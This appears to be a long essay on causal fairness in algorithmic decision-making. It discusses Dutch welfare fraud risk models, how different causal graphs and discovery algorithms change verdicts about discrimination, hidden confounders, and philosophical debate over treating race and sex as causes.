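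These accuracies would be less useful in practice, where violators are a small minority, because most of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 5% of recipients receive welfare unlawfully and that a model is equally accurate for violators and everyone else. If officials inspected 100 people at random, they would find about 5 violators. They would find about 7 if they inspected 100 people flagged by the model with an accuracy of 0.586, and about 10 if they used the model with an accuracy of 0.668.

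The gap in the first row is small, but apart from chance it should be zero, because the model uses only the hidden factors, which are assumed to be independent of ethnicity. If chance were the only cause, the average size of the gap would be about 1.3 times its standard deviation, or roughly 1 point, but it was 1.9 points. The inferred factors probably still contained some information about ethnicity. Helwegen and colleagues had checked for this by eye, using plots that compress the factors into two dimensions, and the two groups seemed to merge during training.

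The third row matters most for the resolving label, because it permits influence through the resolving variables and blocks all other influence. Its accuracy was no better than the second row's. The model never received criminal records or a partner's debt, so this result doesn't show that they fail to help predict unlawful welfare. It received R*, which the decoder generates from H, B and ethnicity. Ethnicity is therefore the only information added to the second model, and the last two rows also show no improvement in accuracy from adding it. In the hiring example, the analyst recomputed a test score but kept the applicant's own noise term, which reflected how well that person had done. FairTrade has no separate noise term for each variable, so R* does not distinguish between two people with the same ethnicity, base variables and hidden factors, even if only one has a criminal record.

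The real criminal records enter only in the fourth row, together with income, education and everything else in X, so we cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.584 to 0.668 comes from them. A model with H, B and the recorded R would have applied the resolving label in its plain form. But it would also have permitted A → X → R → Y while forbidding A → X → Y, and the standard form of FairTrade cannot handle that combination because X is a recanting witness.

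Helwegen and colleagues used the parity scores as a partial check because nobody can observe the same welfare recipient with a different ethnicity. The scores can't confirm that the method blocked the right paths. Helwegen and colleagues point out that a fair model need not score 1 if some path is permitted. A model could also score 1 because two forbidden influences cancel. The fall from 0.981 to 0.949 shows that the groups' treatment diverged as the researchers lifted restrictions, at least in this sample.

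### An audit that failed its own check

Helwegen and colleagues also proposed a way to audit other people's models. The auditor uses the trained autoencoder to produce two versions of each record that differ only in the forbidden influence of the attribute, and gives both to the model. A fair model should make about the same prediction for each version.

This worked on simulated data with known equations. A standard logistic regression had an unfairness score of 0.71. When the researchers held the direct effect of the sensitive attribute constant, the score fell to 0.45, as it should.

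Helwegen and colleagues first checked whether the models under audit could still predict the outcome from rebuilt records in which nobody's ethnicity had changed. Accuracy was 0.67 on the real records, but on the rebuilt ones it fell to 0.57 for a logistic regression and 0.54 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Since guessing gives 0.5, more than half of the accuracy above guessing was lost. They rightly refused to interpret any fairness scores based on the rebuilt records.

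This failure is also a reason for caution about the main experiment. R* is a reconstructed variable too, and it may have added nothing partly because it was reconstructed poorly.

### Crime and debt as resolving variables

Resolving variables are next to the outcome in the graph, and a previous welfare violation would fit that position. None of the variables that Helwegen and colleagues chose is as closely related to the outcome, since a drug or weapons offence has no obvious connection with reporting one's income correctly.

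One could still defend using criminal records, since they concern a person's own conduct. An official may reasonably think that someone who has repeatedly broken the law is more likely to break welfare rules, whatever their ethnicity. But a criminal record also depends on whom the police stop and which cases prosecutors pursue. In *Class outweighs ethnicity in Dutch sentencing gaps*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports on two studies from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. They found that suspects who are unemployed, poorly educated or without a stable home are treated more harshly on average than better-off suspects facing comparable charges. This gap is due less to judges' sentences than to which cases reach them, because the authorities more often settle better-off suspects' cases early and out of court.

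These findings give some support to the decision to block the path from ethnicity through income and education to the criminal record. The path that FairTrade leaves open, A → R → Y, is harder to defend. It carries any influence of ethnicity on criminal records that does not pass through education, income or the other covariates. If two people have similar education and income, but the one with a non-western background is more likely to have a police record, closer attention from the police is one of the first explanations to consider. There may be others, such as differences in neighbourhood or friends that the data do not capture. But the method removes the influence that runs through poverty and permits the part that would include any ethnic profiling by the police.

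A partner's debt is an even weaker candidate for a resolving variable, because it isn't the recipient's own conduct. If ethnicity affects whom people marry, and employers also discriminate against those partners, then ethnicity can lead to a partner's debt by lowering the partner's income. To the extent that X leaves out the partner's circumstances, this influence also counts as part of the permitted path.

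Helwegen and colleagues say that they assigned the labels for research purposes, that nobody uses the model in practice and that choosing the unfair paths is outside the scope of their work. They want to let decision-makers compare predictions under different restrictions. Leaving that choice to decision-makers is sensible, but the experiment compares only different sets of inputs. Each variable keeps the same label in all five rows, so a decision-maker who wanted to know what would happen if debt were no longer labelled as resolving would have to run the experiment again.

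The outcome has a similar weakness, because it records the violations that municipalities found. Suppose two groups of 10,000 recipients each contain 500 violators, and officials inspect a random 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. They will find about 50 violators in the first group and 100 in the second, so the second group will appear to break the rules twice as often. If officials inspect more people in the second group because of their ethnicity, FairTrade can remove the difference as a direct effect. But if they inspect more people with police records, the difference arises through A → R → Y, a path that the method allows.

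### Ethnic bias in Dutch benefit checks

Uneven inspection has distorted Dutch records in at least one documented case. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home had moved out. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* found that DUO recorded more violations among students with a non-European migration background, mainly because it inspected them too often.

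DUO's algorithm did not use ethnicity. It gave higher risk scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters by these characteristics and analysed their scores. The algorithm rated half of the students in one cluster as high-risk, and an estimated 41% of that cluster had a non-European background. In the lowest-risk cluster, it rated 3% as high-risk, and an estimated 10% had a non-European background. The researchers compared the rates of high-risk ratings because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students, and they did not know which of the others had broken the rules.

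An official could argue that distance from the parents is a resolving variable, since a student who lives nearby may find it easier to pretend to have moved out. That argument would need evidence, which DUO does not seem to have had. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that some students received higher scores without proper justification and that DUO never evaluated how the algorithm performed.

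The algorithm was only part of the problem. An investigation by the accounting firm PwC found that DUO's staff carried out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived (DutchNews.nl, 2024). *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports that even among students with low risk scores, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed these disparities. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. That October, a court ruled that evidence from such a discriminatory process was invalid.

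In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International found that its risk model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and that a self-learning mechanism reinforced this pattern. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that Rotterdam's welfare fraud model gave higher risk scores to people who spoke little Dutch. Kilbertus uses language skills as an example of a variable that may be resolving in hiring, but it is much less clear why they should count in a city's fraud detection.

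Amsterdam made a more serious attempt to avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics of welfare applications, none of which referred to ethnicity or gender. The first version flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch did not need investigating.

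The city decided that the model should wrongly flag an equal share of each group, and reweighted the training data to achieve this. The correction worked on one set of applications, but when the city used the model on all new applications in the summer of 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find a problem as those under the old process. The city abandoned the model that November. Like the FairTrade sample, the training data came from past investigations and contained far too many positive cases. More than half were positive, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients.

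By 2026, the debate had moved on to whether the government should use such models at all. Van Trigt's (2026) *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* reports that Amnesty called for a ban on risk profiling in June, citing how little evidence there was that it works. The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government had set up after the childcare scandal, also recommended ending data-driven profiling. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission would prefer agencies to check people at random or check everyone. DUO is nevertheless developing a new detection system, which the education minister has promised to submit to an independent review.

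Random checks would make the labels unnecessary at the selection stage, because ethnicity cannot influence a random selection. They would also show how common violations are in each group, which cannot be learned from DUO's records or the FairTrade data. Inspectors would find fewer violations, but only about 2 fewer per 100 checks than with the counterfactually fair model, if the earlier calculation is roughly right.

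A lottery would not control what officials do after selecting someone. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 journalists revealed an internal analysis of 1,682 case files at UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. In the region around Amsterdam and Utrecht, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines. In the south, they made up 36% of the files and received 71% of the fines. Per file, they therefore received about 3.6 times as many fines as other people around Amsterdam and Utrecht, and 4.4 times as many in the south.

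These raw gaps don't show whether the two groups had committed comparable violations. A 2015 work instruction also listed "country of origin" as a possible sign of a fake employment contract. UWV says nobody ever used this criterion. It apologised for discriminatory remarks by staff. According to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026), however, it maintained that the analysis's data and method were too weak to support conclusions about the fines. UWV expected the results of a broader study later in the year.

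## How different graphs give different verdicts on the same data

Helwegen and colleagues drew their welfare graph mainly from outside knowledge. They had good reason not to rely more on the data, because two causal graphs can fit the same records perfectly and still lead to different conclusions about whether a prediction discriminates.

### Two models behind one dataset

Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two small models, whose graphs they take from Hardt and colleagues. The equations below are theirs, but the hiring story is invented. A is 1 for locally born applicants and −1 for those with a migrant background. Y is 1 for applicants who are suited to the job and −1 for those who are not. X₁ and X₂ are two scores in the applicant's file, and the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

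| Variable | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or −1, equally likely | 1 or −1, equally likely |
| X₁ | Normal with variance 1; its mean is A + 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise A − 1 | A + X₂ |
| Y | 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
| X₂ | X₁ − A | Normal with variance 1 and mean Y |

In the first model, X₁ measures job knowledge. Background influences knowledge, and knowledge alone determines how likely someone is to be suited to the job. X₂ is a corrected score, X₁ minus A. In the second model, background influences suitability directly, and a work sample X₂ measures suitability with some error. The company produces the rating X₁ by adding a point to the work sample for local birth and subtracting a point for a migrant background.

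These models produce exactly the same data. X₂ equals X₁ − A in both, so it is enough to compare the other three variables. A has the same distribution in both. In the second model, X₁ is A + Y plus normal noise, and Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), so for a given A it has the same two-part distribution as in the first model. That leaves the chance that an applicant with a given A and X₁ is suited to the job. The first model sets it at σ(2X₁). In the second, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

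$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid A, X_2)}{P(Y=-1 \mid A, X_2)} = \frac{\sigma(2A)}{\sigma(-2A)} \cdot \frac{e^{-(X_2-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(X_2+1)^2/2}} = e^{2A} \cdot e^{2X_2} = e^{2X_1}$$

Odds of e^(2X₁) correspond to a probability of σ(2X₁), so an applicant's chance is the same in both models. For an applicant with X₁ = 0.5, it is σ(1), or about 0.73. In the second model, this applicant could be a locally born person with a weak work sample of −0.5 or a person with a migrant background and a strong work sample of 1.5. Their chances are 0.88 and 0.12 before anyone sees the work samples, and 0.73 for both afterwards.

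Since this chance rises with X₁ and depends on nothing else, X₁ is the best possible score in both models. In the first model, a company would use X₁ itself. In the second, X₁ adds no information beyond A and X₂, so the company would compute the same score from those two, as A + X₂.

Suppose that X₁ is a resolving variable. In the first model, the only directed path from background to the prediction goes through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the second, background influences the prediction directly and also through suitability and the work sample. Neither path passes through X₁, so the prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination. Both models have the same joint distribution, so no criterion that depends only on that distribution can distinguish them.

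The second verdict depends on how the company computes the score. If it copied the finished rating X₁ from the file instead of adding A to X₂, each applicant's score would stay the same, but every path from A to the score would run through the resolving variable, so there would be no discrimination under the definition. X₁ probably shouldn't be labeled resolving in the second model, where it is only a work sample with a bonus for local birth, but one needs the graph to see that.

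The theorem also covers the best predictor that satisfies equalised odds, which is X₂ in both models. If the true outcome Y is the resolving variable, the verdicts reverse. X₂ passes in the second model, where A influences it only through Y, and fails in the first, where A influences it directly.

Two such different graphs can produce the same data only if faithfulness fails, which means that the data contain an independence that the arrows do not imply. In the second model, background influences suitability directly, yet it gives no further information about suitability once X₁ is known. This independence holds because the rating gives birthplace exactly the weight it has as evidence, and a bonus of half a point would remove it.

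Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such failures arise naturally when people design predictors. Someone who builds a good score tries to weight each piece of evidence properly. Someone who removes a proxy's influence chooses weights that make two paths cancel, as the hiring company did with its weight of −1.5. This argument applies to the rating in the second model and the corrected score in the first, but it gives less reason to expect exact coincidences among characteristics that nobody designed, such as age or health.

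### What algorithms can learn from data

Even when faithfulness holds and no common causes are hidden, several graphs are usually consistent with the data. For example, K → L → M, K ← L ← M and K ← L → M all imply that K and M are independent given L. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and an analyst cannot use observational data to distinguish between graphs in the same class without adding assumptions about the form of the equations.

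Causal discovery algorithms search for this class of graphs. PC tests which variables are independent given others. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rises with fit to the data and falls with complexity. FCI works like PC but allows for hidden common causes.

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues tried these algorithms on 100,000 simulated records from a graph with seven arrows. All three found the right connections but could determine the direction of only four of the seven, and more records would not have helped. A fourth algorithm, LiNGAM, assumes linear equations and non-normal noise. It recovered the whole graph when both assumptions held but got it wrong when the noise was normal.

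The direction of a single arrow decides whether a variable C is a mediator or a confounder, and so which formula gives the total effect of the attribute. In a graph with only A, C and Y, the two formulas are

$$\text{C a mediator:}\quad P(Y=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0)$$

$$\text{C a confounder:}\quad \sum_c \big[P(Y=1 \mid A=1, C=c) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0, C=c)\big]\,P(C=c)$$

Binkytė and colleagues show that the choice of graph can change the verdict on the COMPAS data. They applied four causal discovery methods to race, sex, age, prior offences and violent reoffending within two years. The graphs from PC and FCI had a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while those from GES and the fourth method did not. The total effect of race ranged from 5 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the graph. They treated age and sex as proxies whenever these were mediators. In PC's graphs, the effect through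 these proxies was 9.6 points against non-White defendants if race influenced both age and sex. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed it to 6.4 points in their favour.

Much of this range comes from graphs in which race influences age or sex, which it does not do in reality. Binkytė and colleagues required the algorithms only to place these three variables before the others, and left the arrows among the three open. Every graph in PC's equivalence class has an arrow from race to age, to sex or to both, because two arrows pointing into race would imply different independences. The right graph is therefore probably not in the class. The association between race and age could come from a hidden common cause or from differences in who gets arrested and enters the dataset, but PC assumes that neither exists.

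### Learned graphs in fairness audits

Results can be uncertain even with an expert's help. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of gender on death among 299 patients with heart failure. They drew one graph with a medical expert and used four algorithms to learn others from the data. The expert's graph connected 27 pairs of variables, and each algorithm recovered between 6 and 10 of them.

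| | Expert's graph | Graph learned with FCI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of gender | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect effect of gender | −4.48% | +5.03% |
| Standard deviation of both | Above 39% | Below 10% |

Both effects change sign, but the error bars for the expert's graph are wide enough to include large effects in either direction. The change of sign is therefore weak evidence that gender's effects differ between the two graphs.

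Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs, but every other covariate moved from mediator to confounder. If diabetes is a mediator, an auditor has to ask whether gender's influence through it is acceptable, a question that doesn't arise if diabetes is a confounder, because its contribution then counts as spurious. Diabetes can hardly change a patient's gender, so an association between them would need another source, such as differences in which men and women are admitted to hospital with heart failure.

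The expert's graph is not a fully reliable standard either. It is based on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that it contains cycles, which are not allowed in a causal graph.

With more data, the algorithms still produce different graphs. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the Adult income dataset. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, household role, type of employer and working hours. GES also found the direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race. FCI left the influence of race, sex and age unresolved.

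An auditor who used only GES might report that race does not influence income. Zanna and colleagues point out that this goes well beyond the finding that one procedure identified no path from race to income among the recorded variables. For instance, GES penalizes extra arrows, which can hide a weak influence. Zanna and colleagues do not regard the three graphs as equally credible, and they don't estimate the effects, so their example shows how far the algorithms disagree about paths but not how much the disagreement would change an audit's figures.

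Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, did estimate effects on the same dataset. They counted the paths from sex, age and race to salary in graphs from five methods, three of which ask a language model what causes what:

| Method | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.3861 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.2142 |
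| Language model, asked about each pair of variables | 3 | 401 | 0.3892 |
| Language model, asked for the effects of one variable at a time | 0 | 11 | 0.0001 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 1 | 0 | 0.0077 |

The estimated influence ranges from almost zero to 0.39. Zanna and Sano's own method was the most accurate on a medical graph whose true arrows are known, by the usual combined measure of correct and missing arrows, but it missed race altogether on the income data.

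Another experiment helps explain how an accurate graph can give a wrong verdict. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw graphs for data on Alzheimer's disease. In the reference graph, sex influences a cognitive test score only through brain volume. This effect is −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.44). Twelve of the model's 15 graphs led to a different verdict.

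The most accurate of the three ways of questioning the model led to the wrong verdict in all five runs. Its graphs always lacked the arrow from sex to brain volume. That arrow is one of 19 in the reference graph, but the whole effect passes through it. In four of the five runs, sex had no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for a finding of fairness.

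The graph GES learned from the data gave the right verdict for the wrong reasons. It had nine paths from sex to the test score. The absolute values of their effects added up to about seven times the true effect, but the positive and negative effects mostly cancelled out. Even the effect along the correct path had the wrong sign.

The language model in this experiment was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may well miss fewer arrows. But the usual accuracy scores would still count every arrow equally, while a fairness audit may depend on one or two of them. Anyone who uses a learned graph for an audit should separately check the arrows leaving the sensitive attribute.

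### Adding background knowledge

Valério and colleagues calculate a range of audit results across many plausible graphs. They resample the training data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and list every graph in each resulting equivalence class. Under each graph, they compute what each person's record would be with a different attribute and feed it to the audited model. The analyst can restrict the graphs in advance, for instance by stating that some variables come before others or ruling out a certain arrow.

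The test used simulated data with a randomly assigned attribute A and two other variables, here called V and W. The figures below show, for a logistic regression, the share of people with a negative prediction who would have received a positive one if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| Background knowledge | Average share | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| A comes before V and W | 57.9% | 50 to 66.7% |
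| A does not directly influence V | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| A does not directly influence W | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

Without background knowledge, the audit is almost useless, since anything from perfect fairness to severe discrimination is possible. Adding the true assumption that A comes first is enough to establish that the model is unfair. Forbidding the arrow from A to V instead leads to the opposite verdict, with almost equal confidence. The algorithm then has to account for the association between A and V with an arrow from V to A, although nothing influences A in the simulation. A narrow range of results therefore shows that the remaining graphs agree, but this may be because the analyst has excluded the correct one.

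Valério and colleagues also measure disagreement among the graphs directly. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

They average this over the arrows and scale it so that 0 means complete agreement and 1 means that every arrow appears in half the graphs. This measure is no better at showing whether the graphs are correct. For the arrows among A and its descendants, the graphs agreed more with the mistaken ban on A → V (0.26) than with the correct ordering (0.37).

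Sound background knowledge can even increase disagreement. When Valério and colleagues required age, race, sex and native country to come first in the Adult data graphs, with no arrows between them, the disagreement measure for sex and its descendants rose from 0.65 to 0.76. They explain that the restriction removed unrealistic arrows to which the algorithm had assigned high confidence. The audit result still became clearer, changing from a very uncertain suggestion that the models were fair to a high-confidence finding that they disadvantaged women.

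The audit applied a similar restriction to the COMPAS data. It examined white defendants whom a logistic regression, without access to race, predicted would not reoffend. It estimated that 26.5% of them would have received the opposite prediction had they been African-American, with a range of 24.5% to 29.1% across the possible graphs. For another model, every graph gave 28.8%. That precision is misleading because the range covers only disagreement about the graph. The audit assumes linear equations and no hidden common causes. It also forbids any arrow between race and age, which is reasonable but leaves their association unexplained.

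### Hidden common causes

Unrecorded motivation can distort the estimated direct effect in the hiring example, as described earlier, so it can change the verdict even when every visible arrow is right. Suppose the employment record's noise term, U_X, is motivation, and each unit of it also directly raises the hiring score by c points. The analyst compares applicants with the same job market, record and test score and again finds that local birth adds 1 point, as does each unit of the record. The true effects are 1 + 2c for local birth and 1 − c for each unit of the record, because part of the record's apparent effect comes from motivation. If the true effect of the job market is 1 + c, the data are the same for every value of c.

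| Motivation's direct effect (c) | A → Y | A → X → Y | Unfair points if the record is resolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The total effect of background is always 10 points because motivation and background are independent, but the hidden cause changes how those points are divided between a forbidden path and a permitted one. If c is −0.5, the company's score involves no direct discrimination, although a naive analysis finds some.

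This calculation is a simple sensitivity analysis. The analyst states how strong a hidden cause might be and works out how much the verdict could change. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds of this kind for causal measures of fairness. They also train predictors with a guaranteed limit on how unfair hidden causes could make them, and test this on predictions of prison sentences. Such a guarantee holds only if the hidden causes are no stronger than the analyst allowed, which the analyst cannot confirm from the data.

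Valério and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2019 method by Kilbertus and others, which keeps the graph fixed and varies how closely the hidden causes of different variables are related. A thorough audit would use both methods, because the graph may be both wrong and incomplete. Faults can also interact. *The Fragility of Fairness* offers tools for studying combinations of biases and finds that their joint effect on a fairness measure can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

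### Fair predictions from a partly known graph

An analyst who doesn't know the direction of every arrow in the causal graph may still be able to build a fair predictor. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) shows how to find variables that do not descend from the attribute in any graph of the equivalence class. A prediction that uses only these variables is counterfactually fair whichever graph is true.

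The guarantee depends on having the right class. In one test, GES learned the class from data simulated from graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows. The most cautious predictor had an average unfairness of 0.079, compared with 0.264 for a model that used every variable and zero for one based on the true graph. The standard deviation was 0.215, so a few badly learned graphs probably caused most of the remaining unfairness.

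Caution also costs accuracy, and it may leave nothing to predict from. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, examined 32,581 loan records with age as the sensitive attribute and found no variable that age could not have influenced. They therefore let the model use all variables and train it to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \,\big| P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A=a, R=r)) - P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A=a', R=r)) \big|$$

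Here R stands for the admissible, or resolving, variables, and λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up for fairness. In the experiments, some values of λ made the model nearly as fair as the cautious model and nearly as accurate as an unrestricted one.

The analyst can calculate the penalty without a complete graph. The calculation requires the direction of every arrow between the attribute or an admissible variable and any remaining variable, but not the directions of arrows among the remaining variables. For example, if the hiring company treats the job test as admissible, it must know whether background influences the job market, but not whether the job market influences the employment record or the reverse.

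If the direction of such an arrow is undetermined, Zuo and colleagues average the unfairness over the possible directions. In the hiring example without admissible variables, the total effect is 13.5 points if background influences the job market and 10 if the arrow runs the other way. The average of 11.75 is wrong in both cases. A company that wanted to be sure it didn't underestimate the unfairness would use the larger figure.

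This method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias. It does not yet extend to counterfactual or path-specific fairness, because researchers have not worked out in general when a partly known graph is enough to calculate them.

### Merging and splitting variables

All these methods take the list of variables as given, but choosing a different list can change the labels. Suppose the hiring company's job test has one section on building regulations and one that depends on local idioms. Local birth adds 1 point to each section, and the employment record influences only the regulations section. The equations for the total test score are unchanged, but the company can now call the regulations section resolving and leave the idioms section without a label.

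| Variables in the graph | Resolving variable | Unfair points |
|---|---|---|
| One test score | None | 10 |
| One test score | The whole test | 3 |
| Two section scores | Regulations section | 5 |

The third line counts 1 point from the direct path, 2 from the path through the employment record alone, and 2 from the path through the idioms section. Labeling the total score cannot give this answer, whichever label is used.

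Merging variables removes options in the same way. If the company combines the employment record and the test into one "qualifications" variable, the unfair part can only be 10 points or 1 point. This loss is deliberate in the standard fairness model. Merging can also remove a base variable. A combined measure of someone's job market and employment record depends on migrant background, so a model restricted to variables that migrant background does not influence would have to exclude the job market along with the employment record.

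Real datasets contain such mixtures. For example, the "relationship" variable in the Adult data includes the values "husband" and "wife", which record both marital status and gender. If an analyst split the variable, one part would show whether the person is married, and people could disagree about where it belongs in the graph. The other part would repeat the person's gender.

One method in Binkytė and colleagues' comparison treats each value as a separate variable, such as being under 25 or having many prior offences. A label could then apply to having many prior offences but not to having few. Valério and colleagues also split categories into separate variables before fitting their equations, but each new variable has the same arrows as the original, so splitting a variable doesn't change its role.

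The data are often too coarse for the distinction an analyst wants to make. Zanna and colleagues mention datasets that record how much education people have but not what access they had to it. An analyst using such data might want to permit the influence of what people learned and forbid the influence of unequal access, but would have to give both the same label.

### Separating facts from values

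Zanna and colleagues warn against treating every source of disagreement as the same kind of uncertainty. Evidence can reduce doubts about a hidden cause or the direction of an arrow. For example, a researcher could measure motivation, find out when people moved house or send landlords matched applications from fictional tenants. Such studies cannot by themselves show that it is acceptable for an employer to reward a skill that one group had fewer chances to learn, although evidence that the skill matters for the work would be relevant. Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors record both causal and ethical assumptions on a form called a Causal Card, and that "unresolved" should be an acceptable result.

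In the hiring example, one can separate the two by changing the graph and the labels independently. The table shows how many points are unfair if background has no influence on the job market, and how many if landlords discriminate and local birth raises the job market by 1:

| Resolving variables | Landlords do not discriminate | Landlords discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.5 |
| Employment record | 5 | 6 |
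| Job test | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

Evidence about landlords can settle which column is right, but choosing a row is a judgement about what employers may reward. An audit that reports only the final number hides this difference. Suppose one analyst accepts the employment record as resolving and believes landlords don't discriminate, while another accepts the job test as resolving and believes they do. Both would report 5 unfair points, although they disagree about the facts and about what is fair. If they learned that landlords do discriminate, their figures would become 6 and 5; if they learned the opposite, 5 and 3. In either case, the remaining difference would come entirely from which variable they labelled as resolving.

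## What the sensitive attribute stands for

All the calculations for the hiring company treat migrant background as one thing and the employment record as another. The base and resolving labels both depend on that separation. But it is not obvious what A refers to. In the hiring equations, it seems to refer to three different things:

| Arrow | What A probably stands for |
|---|---|
| A → X (employment record) | How earlier employers reacted to the applicant |
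| A → R (job test) | Where the applicant grew up, and so which local idioms and regulations they know |
| A → Y (hiring score) | The entry for background in the file that the scoring model reads |

These usually go together, so one variable can represent all three. They come apart when someone tries to imagine changing A.

### Imagining a different race or sex

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation". On his view, race cannot be a cause, because no experiment could assign it to people. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (2019), Madras, Creager and colleagues disagree and hold that attributes people cannot change may still have effects.

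Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks the difficulty is often that there are too many possible manipulations. A hypothetical experiment could change a person's appearance, how one interviewer sees them, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities. These changes would have different results, so "the effect of race" has no definite size until the analyst chooses a manipulation.

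The most literal choice is to change race from the start of life. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined an experimenter who alters a fetus's genes so that the child belongs to a different race. Weinberger replies that this is the wrong experiment for someone who was turned down for a job last week, because after a lifetime as a member of another race, that person would probably never have applied. Madras and colleagues note that if race takes its value at conception, every recorded fact about a person comes later. Schooling can then be a mediator, not a background variable.

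The same problem arises with sex. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman with the same husband, he would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. If he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have lost it, which suggests the employer objected to his sexual orientation. Weinberger takes this case from Robin Dembroff, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman, and agrees with them that no neutral fact about the employee determines which comparison to make.

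### The constructivist objection

According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, the trouble goes deeper than the choice of an experiment. They apply their argument to the Berkeley admissions, where Pearl's graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The arrow implies that sex and department choice are separate things, and that one could alter the mechanism connecting them without changing anything else in the graph. Causal theorists call this modularity.
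2. Sex, in the sense that matters for discrimination, is a social position. It consists partly of patterns such as more men than women applying to mathematics departments.
3. The parts that make up a thing are not its effects.
4. Department choice is therefore not an effect of sex, and the arrow misdescribes how they are related.

The first premise is a standard assumption of causal modelling. To calculate a direct effect, the analyst changes the applicant's sex while holding the department fixed, so the two must be able to vary separately.

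The third premise rests on a difference in timing. A cause comes before its effect, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. But a water molecule's atoms make it what it is at every moment. If a chemist removes one hydrogen atom, what remains is no longer water, so it makes little sense to ask how the water would behave without that atom.

The second premise is the most contentious. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann introduce it with an analogy to religion, in which a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Under modularity, an analyst could send all Catholics to a Saturday service at a synagogue without changing what being Catholic means or any of its other effects. They think this is absurd because Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

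To show that sex is similar, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and perhaps wrong, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that concerns the law. That would change if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. So, on this account, rejecting women is a special kind of wrong because of the patterns that a causal graph shows as effects of sex.

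Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that Pearl's Berkeley test, which changes only the sex on the application form, separates sex from department choice, since admissions officers associate mathematics with men. They also doubt that it would help to imagine a world where as many women as men apply to mathematics. Being a woman would mean something different there, so we could not use how women were treated in that world to judge whether admissions in our own are discriminatory.

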